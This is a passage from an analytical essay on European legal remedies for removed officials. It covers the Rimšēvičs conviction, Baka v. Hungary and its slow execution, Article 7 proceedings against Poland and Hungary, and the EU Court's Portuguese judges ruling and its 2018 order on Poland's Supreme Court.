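Annulment was clearly the best of these remedies for the officeholder. A judgment cancelling the end of Jóri's term would have helped him a great deal even in April 2014, and more if it had come after a year. But comparing the two men's results makes the remedy look a little more effective than it was. Latvia had not given Rimšēvičs's post to anyone else, so he had no successor to displace. The Latvian government was not trying to take over the central bank, and it obeyed the ruling, so the case does not show how annulment would work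 against a government determined to resist.

### The governor's later conviction

On 20 December 2023 a court in Jūrmala convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison (The Baltic Times, *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president*, 2023). It also banned him from public office for five years and confiscated about €25,000 and several properties (Central Banking, *Latvian ex-governor Rimšēvičs sentenced to six years in prison*). His co-defendant, the businessman Māris Martinsons, received five years for aiding the bribery. The verdict was not final, and both men said they would appeal (24 News HD, *Latvia's former central bank chief convicted of bribery*, 2023). Rimšēvičs has since lost an appeal in an unrelated case about a fake Covid vaccination certificate, for which he received 350 hours of community service (BB.LV, *Ilmars Rimsevics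 Loses Court Case Again*, 2026).

The first person to benefit from the EU's strongest protection for an independent official was later convicted of corruption. A real drawback of the ruling is that a suspect in a bribery investigation ran a national central bank for the last ten months of his term and could vote on monetary policy for the euro area. His successor, Mārtiņš Kazaks, called the affair a major blow to the reputation of the bank and of Latvia (Baltic News, *Rimsevics case was a major reputational blow for central bank and Latvia*).

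But the ruling did not give him immunity. Prosecutors brought him to trial and won a conviction. Latvia lost the power to keep him from his duties without showing evidence to an outside court. The conviction does not prove that the EU Court was wrong in 2019, because the Court was ruling on what Latvia had put before it. An anti-corruption office may have good reasons to keep its evidence secret early in an investigation. But if it could suspend a governor on secret evidence, any government that controlled its prosecutors could do the same to a governor whose interest rates it disliked.

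It is hard to decide how much proof a state should need before it suspends or removes a governor. Smits's blog post *ECJ annuls a national measure against an independent central banker* mentions a stricter standard for removal over corruption, which would require either an independent court's judgment or incontrovertible evidence. Requiring a conviction protects best against abuse, but here the first verdict came almost six years after the suspension, longer than the five-year minimum term. If states always had to wait for a conviction, a corrupt governor could finish his term. The EU Court's requirement of sufficient indications would allow an earlier suspension if the state was willing to show the judges its evidence.

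## Baka v. Hungary and its execution, 2012–2026

András Baka, the president of Hungary's Supreme Court, could not challenge his dismissal in Luxembourg himself, unlike the Latvian governor, and the European Commission had dropped the issue from its own case. He applied to the Strasbourg Court on 14 March 2012, ten weeks after he lost his post. He won before a Chamber and again before the Grand Chamber, whose judgments are final. But the Grand Chamber ruled a year after his term would have ended, and almost ten years later Hungary still had not changed its law as the judgment required.

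### Baka's removal

Baka had been the first Hungarian judge at the Strasbourg Court, from 1991 to 2008. In June 2009, Parliament elected him president of the Supreme Court to a six-year term. He also headed the council that then ran the courts, and his job included commenting on bills that affected them.

In 2011 Baka criticised several of the new government's bills, and condemned the lower retirement age for judges as a purge of the judiciary, according to Scottish Legal News' *Former ECtHR judge appointed Hungary president after criticising Orbán's attacks on judiciary*. At first the government said he would stay. As late as October 2011, the state secretary for justice said publicly that only the Supreme Court's name would change. Baka criticised the reforms again in a speech to parliament in early November. Later that month members of the governing party proposed ending his term when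 the new constitution took effect, and parliament agreed. He lost the Supreme Court presidency on 1 January 2012, about three and a half years early.

Parliament also required the president of the renamed court, the Curia, to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. The Polish Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights noted that this ruled Baka out, because he had spent most of his career in Strasbourg. He remained a judge and later presided over a panel at the Curia.

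### Access to a court when the constitution removes a judge

Article 6 of the Convention guarantees a fair hearing before a court in disputes about "civil rights and obligations", but not every dispute between a state and its officials qualifies. Baka therefore had to show first that Hungarian law gave him at least an arguable right to finish his term, and then that this right was "civil".

On the first point, the Grand Chamber looked at the rules in force when parliament elected Baka, which had given him a six-year term. One could object that the constitution itself had since ended that term, leaving him no right to the post. Strasbourg Observers (2016), a blog on the Court's case law, explains that the Court could not use the new legislation to decide what right he had, because he was disputing that very legislation.

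For the second point the judges used the Eskelinen test, named after a 2007 judgment against Finland. Under this test Article 6 covers a dispute between a state and an official unless the state meets both of these conditions:

1. National law expressly excluded the post or category of staff from access to a court.
2. Objective grounds in the state's interest justify the exclusion.

Hungary failed the first condition. In the few earlier cases where a state had met it, the exclusion had been clear and express, according to a summary of the judgment by the legal database Lexploria. No Hungarian law expressly barred a president of the Supreme Court from challenging his dismissal. Baka had no court to turn to because parliament had put the dismissal into legislation of constitutional rank, which the Constitutional Court could not review. The Grand Chamber added that a law can exclude someone from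 court only if it is compatible with the rule of law, which in principle requires a general rule, so a provision written for one person did not qualify.

Once Article 6 applied, the breach was clear, because no court had examined the dismissal. The ruling was important for any country whose government can amend the constitution alone. If writing the dismissal into the constitution had been enough to defeat the claim, judges would have lost their protection against the governments most able to remove them.

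### Dismissal as a punishment for speech

Baka also relied on Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. He had to show that Hungary had removed him because of what he said. The government denied this, arguing that the Curia was a new court with different duties, so his post had ended with the old court.

The Grand Chamber inferred from the order of events that Baka had lost his post for criticising the reforms. Officials had said that he would stay, he had kept criticising, and soon afterwards parliament ended his term. The judges held that this was enough initial evidence to require the government to prove another reason, and it could not. The Curia's duties were not different enough to explain a change of president, and nobody had questioned Baka's competence or conduct.

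Hungary argued that Baka's dismissal served judicial independence. The judges found that it had no legitimate aim connected with the reform and was not necessary in a democratic society. Baka had both a right and a duty to comment on changes to the courts, as the International Commission of Jurists' *European Court* stressed. His dismissal also had a "chilling effect", discouraging other judges from joining the debate.

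This method works well for an official who has criticised the government in public. If the government removed an official as a precaution, before he had said anything, he would have much less evidence to show the Court. Baka's vice-president, Erményi, won a separate case over his removal by ordinary law. The judges found that his removal, too, had no legitimate aim.

Fifteen of the seventeen judges in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016) found both violations. Aleš Pejchal and Krzysztof Wojtyczek dissented. Wojtyczek argued that Baka had made his statements as the head of a state institution, so they were acts of public power rather than a private person's speech. His objection has some merit, because human rights treaties mainly protect people against the state. But if it had prevailed, the officials best placed to warn the public about a judicial reform would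 have had the least protection for doing so.

### Armenia's constitutional judges

Seven years later the Strasbourg Court rejected a similar complaint in *Gyulumyan and Others v. Armenia*. Since 2015 Armenia's constitution had limited new Constitutional Court judges to one 12-year term and the court's president to one six-year term. Those already in office could stay until retirement, as Public Radio of Armenia explained. In 2020, two years after the "Velvet Revolution" brought a new government to power, parliament ended this exception with a constitutional amendment that no court could review. Three judges lost their seats, and Hrayr Tovmasyan lost the court's presidency.

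The four asked the Strasbourg Court to suspend the amendment and keep them in office while it considered the case. The Court refused in July 2020 because the request fell outside its rule on interim measures, according to Panorama.am's *ECHR rejects request to apply interim measure in case over constitutional changes* (2020). The Court uses that rule mainly where someone faces irreparable harm such as death or torture, though it later ordered interim measures for some Polish judges.

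In November 2023 a Chamber unanimously declared the application inadmissible. It accepted that the four had an arguable right to serve until retirement, as Baka had to serve his six-year term. But it held that objective grounds justified excluding them from court, which met the second Eskelinen condition. The European Court of Human Rights' *Inadmissibility decision concerning Armenia* (2023) describes the context as the revolution, the new government and its efforts against corruption. The Chamber also rejected their complaint about private life, and they could not appeal.

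The two cases differ mainly in the kind of measure. Hungary's parliament wrote a provision aimed at one man who had criticised it, while Armenia's extended to sitting judges a term limit that already applied to new ones. A state must be able to reform its constitutional court without waiting decades because one judge expected to stay until retirement.

But a government can often exploit this distinction by describing the people it wants to remove in general terms, such as their age or years of service, which strengthens its case in Strasbourg. The EU Court was stricter about regulators. It ruled in the cases of Jóri and the Spanish telecoms board that even a real reorganisation did not by itself justify ending a term early.

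### What Baka received

The Grand Chamber awarded Baka €70,000 for damage and €30,000 for costs, and Hungary paid. The court did not order Hungary to reinstate him, repeal the provisions that had removed him or replace his successor.

The Strasbourg Court sometimes goes further, as in *Oleksandr Volkov v. Ukraine* (2013), when it told Ukraine to reinstate a dismissed Supreme Court judge as soon as possible. Volkov returned in 2015, after the government that was in office when he was dismissed had fallen. Baka, however, had no term left to return to by the time of the final judgment in his case.

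Baka's original term expired during the appeal stage. A Chamber had found both violations in May 2014, when about 13 months of the term remained. Hungary asked for the case to go to the Grand Chamber, so the Chamber's judgment never became final, and the second ruling took two more years.

| Event | Date | Time since removal |
|---|---|---|
| Application to Strasbourg | 14 March 2012 | 2 months |
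| Chamber judgment | May 2014 | 2 years 5 months |
| End of Baka's original term | June 2015 | 3 years 6 months |
| Grand Chamber judgment | 23 June 2016 | 4 years 6 months |
| Interim resolution | 9 March 2022 | 10 years 2 months |
| Committee of Ministers' review | 9–11 June 2026 | 14 years 5 months |

(Times are to the nearest month.)

### Two missing reforms

The payment settled Baka's own claim. The Committee of Ministers has had the wider reforms on its agenda since 2017. In 2019 it closed Erményi's case but kept the question of those reforms open under Baka's. It has pressed Hungary on two points.

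The first is court review of impeachments. In 2012, after removing Baka, parliament gave itself a permanent power to impeach the Curia's president by a two-thirds majority. The president cannot appeal to a court. The Committee wants an independent judicial body to review any decision to impeach.

The second is judges' freedom to speak. Hungary was supposed to evaluate its laws on the status of judges and the running of the courts, and show that the chilling effect on judges' speech had ended.

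Neither reform is technically hard. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026), submitted to the Committee of Ministers, says that the judgment does not require "complex general measures", only legislation that meets the Convention's standards. The delay is therefore better evidence of unwillingness than it would be in a case that required rebuilding prisons.

### Execution, 2020–2025

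In 2020 parliament elected a new president of the Curia who had never been a judge, over the objection of the National Judicial Council. According to the Helsinki Committee, as summarised in the European Implementation Network's *Baka v. Hungary*, parliament made the candidate eligible through legislation written for one person, as it had done in 2011 to keep an experienced judge out of the post.

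Hungary's justice minister told the Committee of Ministers in March 2021 that everything the Strasbourg Court had criticised came from a single constitutional reform, which was complete. The Committee asked for more information that September, and Hungary did not reply.

In March 2022 the Committee adopted an interim resolution, a formal way to put public pressure on a state while its case is still open. The Council of Europe's *Interim Resolution CM/ResDH(2022)47* (2022) expressed "grave concern" at the lack of progress and strongly urged Hungary to introduce court review of impeachments. It also asked for the evaluation of the laws on judges and set a deadline of 30 September 2022 for an updated action plan explaining how Hungary would carry out the judgment.

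The Committee was softer on the method parliament had used against Baka. It recalled that Hungary had no safeguard against another constitutional provision aimed at a particular judge. But it noted that nothing similar had happened since 2012 and took the minister's statement as a commitment that it would not happen again. That commitment was a weak substitute for a safeguard, though it is hard to see what safeguard would have bound a majority able to rewrite the constitution.

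The judicial reform of May 2023 strengthened the National Judicial Council to meet commitments to the EU. It also changed the eligibility rules for the Curia's president and banned his re-election, but parliament could still impeach him without court review. The reform also allowed him to stay in office indefinitely after his term, so a minority in parliament could keep him there by blocking a successor. The EU, unlike the Committee of Ministers, could release money in return for reforms, which probably explains why the reform met the EU's demands but not those arising from *Baka*.

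In June 2024 the Committee again asked for an updated action plan, with a deadline of 30 October. Hungary sent a report on 20 December that contained nothing new, according to Amnesty International Hungary's *NGO communication under Rule 9(2)* (2026). In January 2025 Hungary pointed to a pay rise for judges.

In March 2025 the Committee regretted that Hungary still had not analysed how its rules on judges' speech worked in practice. It called for high-level talks that year and invited the responsible minister to its meeting in June 2026. Its chair had also once written to the government at the Committee's request (Council of Europe, *The Committee of Ministers invites its Chair to send a letter*). By then, according to the Helsinki Committee's count, it had adopted nine decisions on the case, including the interim resolution. It had not referred the case back to the Strasbourg Court, a step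 it did take against Türkiye in the Kavala case.

### Judges who spoke out

On 27 March 2026, the government submitted a new action plan, which mentioned a draft amendment that the justice ministry had prepared after talks with the Council of Europe. The Helsinki Committee and Amnesty wrote to the Committee of Ministers about the plan in April. The Helsinki Committee objected that the plan did not specify whether the amendment dealt with court review, judges' speech or both, and that the judges' own council had apparently had no part in preparing it. Amnesty added that the government had not yet sent a draft to parliament.

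Both organisations also described recent pressure on judges. In March 2025 Prime Minister Viktor Orbán included judges in a speech about "bugs" that had survived the winter. That December a court temporarily banned distribution of a pro-government tabloid's special edition on the opposition Tisza party's alleged tax plans. A minister then called the judge a "TISZA judge", and a private individual reported her to the police for abuse of office.

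Hungarian courts nevertheless protected some of those who spoke out. András Kovács headed a panel at the Curia that had ruled against the government in politically sensitive cases. The Curia dissolved the panel in January 2024 when it changed how it allocated cases. When Kovács tried to publish a study about this, the Curia's president banned the publication and, in November 2024, suspended him for two years from leading a panel. The Budapest Regional Court ruled the suspension void in March 2025, and the appeal court agreed in June. In November the Curia's president withdrew his request for further review, and Kovács returned as acting head of a panel.

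Kovács got his role back about a year after losing it, with half the suspension still to run. The courts could help him because the suspension was an administrative decision with no basis in statute. If parliament had written the suspension into the constitution, the courts would have been as powerless as they were in 2012.

In October 2024 the Curia dismissed a chief adviser, reportedly for planning to publish a paper in which her co-author would discuss the Curia's lack of independence. The first-instance court ruled the dismissal unlawful, citing *Baka* for the principle that statements about judicial independence by people working in the justice system deserve strong protection. The judgment therefore helped at least one person in Hungary while the government was failing to execute it, because some judges were still independent enough to apply it.

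### The 2026 review and Baka's return to public office

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won more than two-thirds of the seats. The Committee of Ministers reviewed *Baka* on 9–11 June, a month after Magyar took office, and adopted another decision but not a second interim resolution. The only interim resolution it adopted that week concerned Azerbaijan, according to the Council of Europe's *Implementing the European Court's judgments* (2026). The new Hungarian government had promised to restore the rule of law, which was a good reason to wait.

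Some progress came from Hungary's own institutions. On 11 June the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by the Curia's president to the judges' code of ethics, which gives judges more freedom to criticise legislation. It also told parliament to pass statutory guarantees by 31 March 2027 for cases where ethical rules affect judges' legal status. In July parliament adopted the Seventeenth Amendment to the constitution. It would give the judiciary a more decisive role in appointing and removing the Curia's president, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026). The amendment could meet the demand for court review if an independent judicial body can examine parliament's decision.

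The same amendment ended the term of Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, an ally of Orbán. On 11 August parliament elected Baka to replace him, by 140 votes to six. Baka took office on 19 August, according to *András Baka elected as Hungary's new President* (2026), from the Sándor Palace, the president's office. The presidency is largely ceremonial, and Baka's election did not undo his dismissal from the Supreme Court.

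Baka has defended removing officials associated with the previous government. According to Scottish Legal News, he accepted that a country under the rule of law cannot use such extraordinary measures, but said that "Hungary became a captured state under Orbán". The Strasbourg Court gave weight to a similar context in *Gyulumyan*, a case against Armenia, which Hungary can cite if an official removed in 2026 applies to the Court and relies on *Baka*.

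## Article 7 proceedings against Poland and Hungary, 2014–2026

The European courts and the Venice Commission usually examined one law or one dismissal at a time. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets the EU's governments judge a member state's conduct as a whole, and take away its vote in the Council if they find a serious enough breach. The European Commission started this procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in 2018. Neither country lost any rights, and the Council never voted on whether there was a risk to the EU's values, the mildest finding Article 7 allows.

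### Three decisions and their majorities

Article 2 of the treaty lists the values, which include democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. The Treaty of Amsterdam introduced Article 7 in 1999 and the Treaty of Nice developed it in 2001, according to European Movement Ireland (2025), a pro-EU association. The Nice version added an early step that lets the Council find a risk of a breach before one has occurred. In 2000, 14 governments cut back their contacts with Austria after a far-right party joined its government, and the treaty gave them no way to issue a formal warning first.

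The accused state has no vote on any of the decisions. Article 354 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also leaves it out of the count, so the other 26 members decide.

| Decision | Who can propose it | Who decides | Majority | Votes among 26 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk of a serious breach | A third of the states, the Commission or Parliament | Council | Four-fifths | 21 in favour |
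| Serious and persistent breach | A third of the states or the Commission | European Council | Unanimity, though abstentions do not block | None against |
| Suspension of rights | Not specified | Council | 72 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of their population | 19 in favour |

The European Parliament must also consent to either finding. The Council must hear the accused state before finding a clear risk. It may also send that state recommendations "in accordance with the same procedure", so even a recommendation needs 21 votes.

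Fewer governments are needed to suspend a state's vote than to find a risk of a breach, but the European Council must first find unanimously that a breach exists. Press accounts often say simply that sanctions require unanimity, which is right in effect. Governments could also go straight to finding a breach, since the treaty does not require them to find a risk first.

A state whose voting rights were suspended would still have to obey EU law. Suspension could help a dismissed judge only indirectly, if the government wanted its vote back badly enough to change its policies.

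### How one ally blocks a sanction

A finding that Poland is in serious and persistent breach fails if Hungary votes against it, even if the other 25 governments vote for it. Poland can block a finding against Hungary in the same way. Neither needs the support of a third government, and each has a strong reason to protect the other because it may need the other's vote. An abstention would not block the finding, so the ally has to oppose it openly in front of the other leaders, but a government that already faces the same accusation has little to lose by doing so.

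In January 2016, days before the Commission opened its inquiry into Poland, Orbán said that Hungary would never support sanctions against the country. From then on, any vote on sanctions was expected to fail.

Kim Lane Scheppele suggested a way round this that the EU never tried. It could proceed against both countries, then argue that neither should vote on the other. But Article 354 excludes only "the Member State in question", and that singular phrase probably does not cover a second accused state. Taking away a government's vote because it has also been accused would also impose part of the penalty before any finding.

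Hungary was still protected from Article 7 sanctions after it lost Poland as an ally. Poland changed government in December 2023, and the following month Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said he would not agree to punish Hungary. Any one of the other 26 member states can block sanctions, so a government that loses one ally can look for another.

### The 2014 Framework and the proposal against Poland

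In 2012 José Manuel Barroso, then president of the Commission, called Article 7 the "nuclear option" and said the EU needed something between that and persuasion. In March 2014 the Commission adopted its Rule of Law Framework, a structured exchange with a government before any use of Article 7. The Commission first assesses the situation and sends the government an opinion. If that does not help, it issues a public recommendation with a deadline and monitors the government's response. If the government still refuses to comply, the Commission may propose using Article 7.

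In May 2014 the Council's legal service objected that the treaties gave the Commission no power to create the Framework. The Commission answered that it was only preparing a proposal it already had the right to make. The Commission never used the Framework against Hungary, although Hungary's conduct was one of the reasons for creating it.

The Commission first used its Rule of Law Framework in January 2016, over the Polish government's treatment of the Constitutional Tribunal. It sent Poland an opinion that June and a recommendation in July. It issued a second recommendation in December 2016, the month the governing party's choice became the Tribunal's president, and a third in July 2017. It issued the fourth on 20 December 2017, together with the Article 7 proposal.

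The Framework therefore took almost two years, and by the end the institution it was meant to save was under new control. It could have worked with a government that had made a mistake and wanted help correcting it. Poland's government instead used the time to pass more laws, and each missed deadline led to another recommendation.

The Article 7 proposal did not speed things up. The Council heard Poland three times in 2018, and then not again until June 2021.

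### Parliament's proposal against Hungary

The Commission made no proposal against Hungary, so Parliament did. On 12 September 2018 it adopted a report by Judith Sargentini, a Dutch Green member, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. Article 354 requires two-thirds of the votes cast in Parliament and a majority of all its members. Hungary challenged the vote in the EU Court, arguing that abstentions should count as votes cast. Counting them would have cut the yes share from 69 per cent to under 65, below the two-thirds required. The court rejected that argument in June 2021, so the proposal stood.

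The proposal came too late for András Baka and András Jóri, whose original terms had already run out. The first hearing was held a year later, in September 2019. European Movement Ireland counts eight hearings up to 27 May 2025, mainly on checks and balances, corruption, civil society, the media and the rights of LGBTQI people. The ninth was on 21 October 2025. Agence Europe's *“Hungary continues to reject concerns”, laments Marie Bjerre* reports that Bjerre, a Danish minister, said afterwards that Hungary still rejected the other governments' concerns and called the procedure politically motivated. The Council heard Hungary's new government in June 2026, which makes at least ten hearings in under seven years.

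None of them led to a recommendation. Nine Hungarian organisations complained of this before the October 2025 hearing, in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Questions and recommendations for Hungary in the Article 7 procedure*. There was still no recommendation in June 2026, according to the Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026).

### Why the Council never voted

The alliance between Hungary and Poland explains why nobody expected sanctions, but not why the Council failed to find a clear risk. That finding requires a four-fifths majority, which takes six governments to block. The Hungarian daily Népszava attributes the absence of a vote to a lack of support among the other states (Népszava's *Az Európai Bizottság üdvözli a Szuverenitásvédelmi Hivatal megszüntetését*).

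Supporters of a finding against Hungary may have been only a few votes short by the end. European Movement Ireland reports that 20 governments signed a declaration in May 2025 condemning the Hungarian law used to ban Pride marches, and a finding of a clear risk would have needed 21 votes. But signing a declaration about one law is easier than voting that another member state endangers the EU's values, so some of the 20 might not have voted for the finding.

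The two obstacles were connected, because if an ally was certain to veto the finding of a breach, a finding of a clear risk could lead only to embarrassment. A failed vote would also have let Orbán claim that the other governments had cleared him. Even ministers who thought the risk obvious therefore had reason to wait until they were sure they had enough votes.

The Council could wait because the treaty provides only that it "may" find a risk and sets no deadline for deciding. European Movement Ireland notes that neither the number of hearings nor the length of the procedure is limited, and that the Council decides how hearings run. The government holding the Council's presidency, which rotates every six months, largely controls the agenda. Hungary held the presidency in the second half of 2024, and the Council held no hearing on Hungary in those six months. The EU Court offers little help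 because only the accused state can challenge an Article 7 finding, and only on procedural grounds.

A government facing Article 7 proceedings also keeps its veto over EU decisions that require unanimity. Hungary used its veto to block or delay decisions on sanctions against Russia and aid to Ukraine. The European Parliament later accused it of using the veto to extract concessions on the rule of law. Governments that wanted Hungary's agreement on Ukraine had a reason not to provoke it over its courts.

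Party ties are another explanation, and a popular one. The Croatian news site tportal reports that Fidesz belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the alliance of Europe's centre-right parties, from 2000 until 2021, when it left to avoid likely expulsion. The EPP was Parliament's largest group, and many heads of government belonged to it. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat in the European Parliament, accuses the EPP of looking away for more than ten years.

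Her charge is most convincing for the years before 2018, when Hungary had already rewritten its constitution and nobody had started the procedure. It explains less of what followed. Most EPP members who took part in the 2018 vote supported the proposal. The Council still had not voted on Hungary five years after Fidesz left the EPP in 2021. It did not vote on Poland either, though Poland's Law and Justice party never belonged to the EPP. Party loyalty probably delayed the start of the Hungarian case more than it held up the Council later.

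### Dialogue as a purpose in itself

Defenders of the procedure would say that this account judges it by the wrong standard. The Nice version was meant to warn a government and open a discussion with it, with suspension held in reserve. On their view, a hearing at which a government has to explain itself to 26 others already counts as a result.

The Helsinki Committee's June 2026 report lists 13 areas covered by the Article 7 case against Hungary, including elections, media freedom and the rights of the Roma minority, and notes that other EU procedures omit or cannot reach some of them. Parliament sent two delegations and produced long reports, in 2022 and 2025, which kept attention on the subject between court cases. Judges in other countries also used the Article 7 proposal on Poland as evidence when deciding whether to surrender suspects to Poland.

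But in a dialogue, the Council should at some point tell the other side what to do. Népszava observes that the Article 7 procedure, unlike the release of frozen EU money, came with no concrete requirements. The Council could have set them through recommendations, its main tool by the defenders' own standard, but did not. A Hungarian minister could therefore attend every hearing, reject every concern and leave without a list of changes to make.

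In 2025 Parliament adopted a resolution, by 415 votes to 193, saying that the lack of decisive action by the Commission and the Council had contributed to the erosion of democracy in Hungary. According to the European Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary*, members regarded any further delay as a violation of the rule of law by the Council itself. They asked the Commission and the member states to start proceedings for a serious and persistent breach, a step Parliament cannot propose itself.

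It is hard to know how much the delay mattered. A finding of a clear risk would have carried no penalty, and Orbán had often ignored criticism before. But it would have been a judgment by the other governments' ministers rather than by experts or members of parliament, and he never had to face one.

### Poland's case closes

The Commission ended the Polish case by withdrawing its own proposal in May 2024, about five months after Donald Tusk's government took office. It could do so without a vote by the governments because the Council had not acted on the proposal.

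It is less clear what Poland had done to earn this. Genovese (2026) writes in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* that the new government had brought Poland back into line with the Commission's requests on judicial independence. European Movement Ireland more cautiously cites steps taken and commitments made. This is more accurate, because the main bill to restore the National Council of the Judiciary had not become law. The Commission was trusting a government that wanted to comply, but gave up one means of pressure before the reforms were complete.

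### Hungary's reforms and the question of timing

After Tisza's victory in April 2026, the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, wanted Hungary's case closed as well. Tisza belongs to the EPP, whose leader, Manfred Weber, called for closure that month. In June Magyar met Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and announced that they had agreed the procedure should end by the autumn. Her office said only that members would take concrete progress into account, according to a Politico report relayed by the Ukrainian agency УНН in *Мадьяр и Метсола обсудили возможную отмену процедуры ЕС по верховенству права* (2026).

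The Helsinki Committee, a critic of the old government, thought a decision in June would be premature because no one could judge laws until they were working in practice. It also warned that the new government had its own two-thirds majority, and that democracy could not depend on the self-restraint of whoever held one. That warning follows directly from the Orbán years, when such a majority was the main instrument of capture.

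A delegation from Parliament's civil liberties committee, led by the Belgian liberal Sophie Wilmès, visited Budapest from 26 to 28 October. Wilmès called the change since a 2025 visit striking, according to the Czech site Volný's *Magyar mění Maďarsko rychlostí, která překvapila i europoslance*. The delegation praised the pace of reform but still had doubts about judicial independence, the prosecution of high-level corruption, media ownership and LGBTIQ+ rights. Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green member in charge of the file, stressed that Parliament's concerns went well beyond the conditions for EU money. The delegation reached no conclusion on ending the procedure.

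Fidesz and its allies in the Patriots for Europe group had wanted the delegation to visit two former ministers and a former mayor in detention. The other groups refused, according to *Brüsszelnek még mindig nem elég* (2026) in Origo, which is sympathetic to Fidesz.

Parliament debated the case on 24 November. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for the rule of law, spoke of important progress and work still to do. In *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, the EPP Group argued for closure because Hungary was no longer breaching the EU's values. Tomas Tobé, speaking for the group, wanted the Commission to keep monitoring the reforms after closure. Wilmès suggested that Parliament reconsider the file as encouragement, but without giving Hungary a blank cheque, while Dobrev said that proof and control were better than trust (ABC Color's *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente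 a Hungría* (2026)).

The sharpest criticism came from the right. Kinga Gál of Fidesz complained that the EU was applauding the removal of Hungary's president and the early end of four constitutional judges' terms (Origo, *Brüsszel megdicsérte a Tisza-kormányt az LMBTQ-jogok kiterjesztése miatt*, 2026). Patryk Jaki, a Polish conservative, said the EU had frozen Poland's money over similar measures (Magyar Nemzet, *Orbán Viktor politikáját is példaként említette, amikor nekiment Brüsszelnek az osztrák képviselő*, 2026). Both outlets are close to Fidesz.

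Gál's own party had used a constitutional change to end Baka's term, which weakens her standing to object, but the objection still deserves an answer. Ending sitting judges' terms by constitutional amendment was one of the methods European bodies had criticised in Hungary, and it is still unsafe when the motive is better. The Council could have answered more easily if it had ever set out what Hungary had to do. Without such a list, some people will see closing the case as a reward for allies, while others will think the Council has changed its requirements if it keeps the case open.

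### The majority needed to withdraw the proposal

As of late November 2026, Parliament had not voted on withdrawal. According to press accounts of the debate, a vote was expected in December. Strik had earlier told Genovese that her report would be ready in early 2027. Her criteria included repeal of the law restricting content about homosexuality and gender transition.

The accounts also disagree about the majority needed to withdraw the proposal. УНН reports that a majority of members is enough. Tportal and Genovese both give two-thirds, which Genovese calculates as at least 480 of the 719 members. That number is too high unless every member votes for or against, because Article 354 requires two-thirds of the votes cast, provided that these also amount to a majority of members (360 of 719). This rule probably applies to withdrawal, since Article 354 covers Parliament's votes "for the purposes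 of Article 7" and it would be odd if undoing a proposal were easier than making it. One could still argue that an ordinary majority would do, because neither article mentions withdrawing a proposal.

The difference could decide the result. The EPP has 184 members, and the three groups to its right have almost 200. Those three groups have always opposed the procedure, so tportal expects them to vote to end it, even though this would give a success to a government they accuse of holding political prisoners. With the EPP, they would have about 380 votes, far short of 480. If abstentions don't count, 380 votes would be enough as long as no more than 190 members voted against. Socialists and liberals unwilling to endorse Magyar's government so soon could therefore let the withdrawal pass by abstaining, though the EPP and the three groups would need almost all their members present.

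Parliament's proposal stays before the Council unless Parliament withdraws it, and the Council still has no deadline for voting on it. A resolution that only praises Hungary or calls for closure would therefore not end the proceedings. HírTV's *Brüsszel dicséri a reformokat, a Patrióták jogsértéseket emlegetnek* (2026) rightly distinguishes between a resolution of Parliament and a procedural decision by the Council.

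## EU Court orders and daily fines against Poland, 2018–2025

While the Council held hearings on Poland under Article 7, the EU Court issued orders that Poland was legally bound to obey. One put judges back in their posts within weeks. Poland resisted another for almost two years and incurred more than €550 million in fines. Both orders relied on a ruling about judges' pay in Portugal.

### The Portuguese judges' case

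In October 2014 Portugal cut public salaries above €1,500 a month by up to 10 per cent, to reduce its budget deficit under an EU rescue programme. The cut applied to the president, ministers, soldiers and judges alike. A judges' union sued on behalf of members of the Court of Auditors, arguing that the cut endangered their independence. Portugal's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU Court whether EU law prohibited the cut.

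The union relied on Article 19 of the Treaty on European Union, which obliges member states to provide "remedies sufficient to ensure effective legal protection" in the fields covered by EU law. According to a speech at the general assembly of the European Network of Councils for the Judiciary, ENCJ (2026), the EU Court had until then thought it enough for states to give their courts the power to hear such claims. In February 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Associação Sindical dos Juízes Portugueses v Tribunal de Contas* (2018), went further. It reasoned in four steps:

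1. Article 19 gives concrete form to the rule of law, one of the values on which the EU is founded.
2. National courts share with the EU Court the task of applying EU law.
3. People have effective legal protection only if the court hearing their claim is independent.
4. Each state must therefore guarantee the independence of any court that may have to rule on EU law.

The fourth step made the ruling apply widely, because almost any ordinary court may face a question of EU law. The Court of Auditors qualified because disputes about EU funds could come before it, even though this dispute was about salaries. The blog EU Law Analysis (2018) described the requirement as only a "virtual link" to EU law and called the approach ground-breaking but compelling.

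The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also guarantees an independent court, but it binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. A government that lowered its judges' retirement age could argue that it was not implementing EU law, but it could not use that defence against Article 19.

The Portuguese judges lost because the EU Court found that the pay cut, which was limited, temporary and not aimed only at them, did not impair their independence. *Judicial serendipity* (2018), a case note, observed that anyone could have predicted this result. The Court had announced a far-reaching principle in a case that required no change from Portugal, five weeks before a new law on Poland's Supreme Court took effect.

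The European Commission deserves little credit for the ruling, since it had objected that the Portuguese court had not explained why it was asking about these provisions. But the Commission gained more from the ruling than anyone else. It could now sue a government for undermining the independence of its courts, whereas in 2012 it had been able to attack Hungary's forced retirements only as age discrimination.

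### The 2018 order on Poland's Supreme Court

On 3 April 2018, a new Polish law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. Judges already over 65 had to leave on 4 July unless the Polish president allowed them to stay. The law set no criteria for that decision and provided no appeal. EUbusiness reported that the Commission counted 27 of the 72 sitting judges at risk, including the First President, whose six-year constitutional term would end early. The Commission sued Poland on 2 October and asked for an interim order. On 19 October the EU Court's vice-president ordered Poland to suspend the new age limit, restore the judges to the same posts on the same terms, and appoint nobody in their place. On 21 November Poland's parliament "bowed" to the order, as AFP's *EU court orders Poland to suspend Supreme Court retirements* (2018) put it, by passing a law that reversed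 the retirements, and the judges returned to work.

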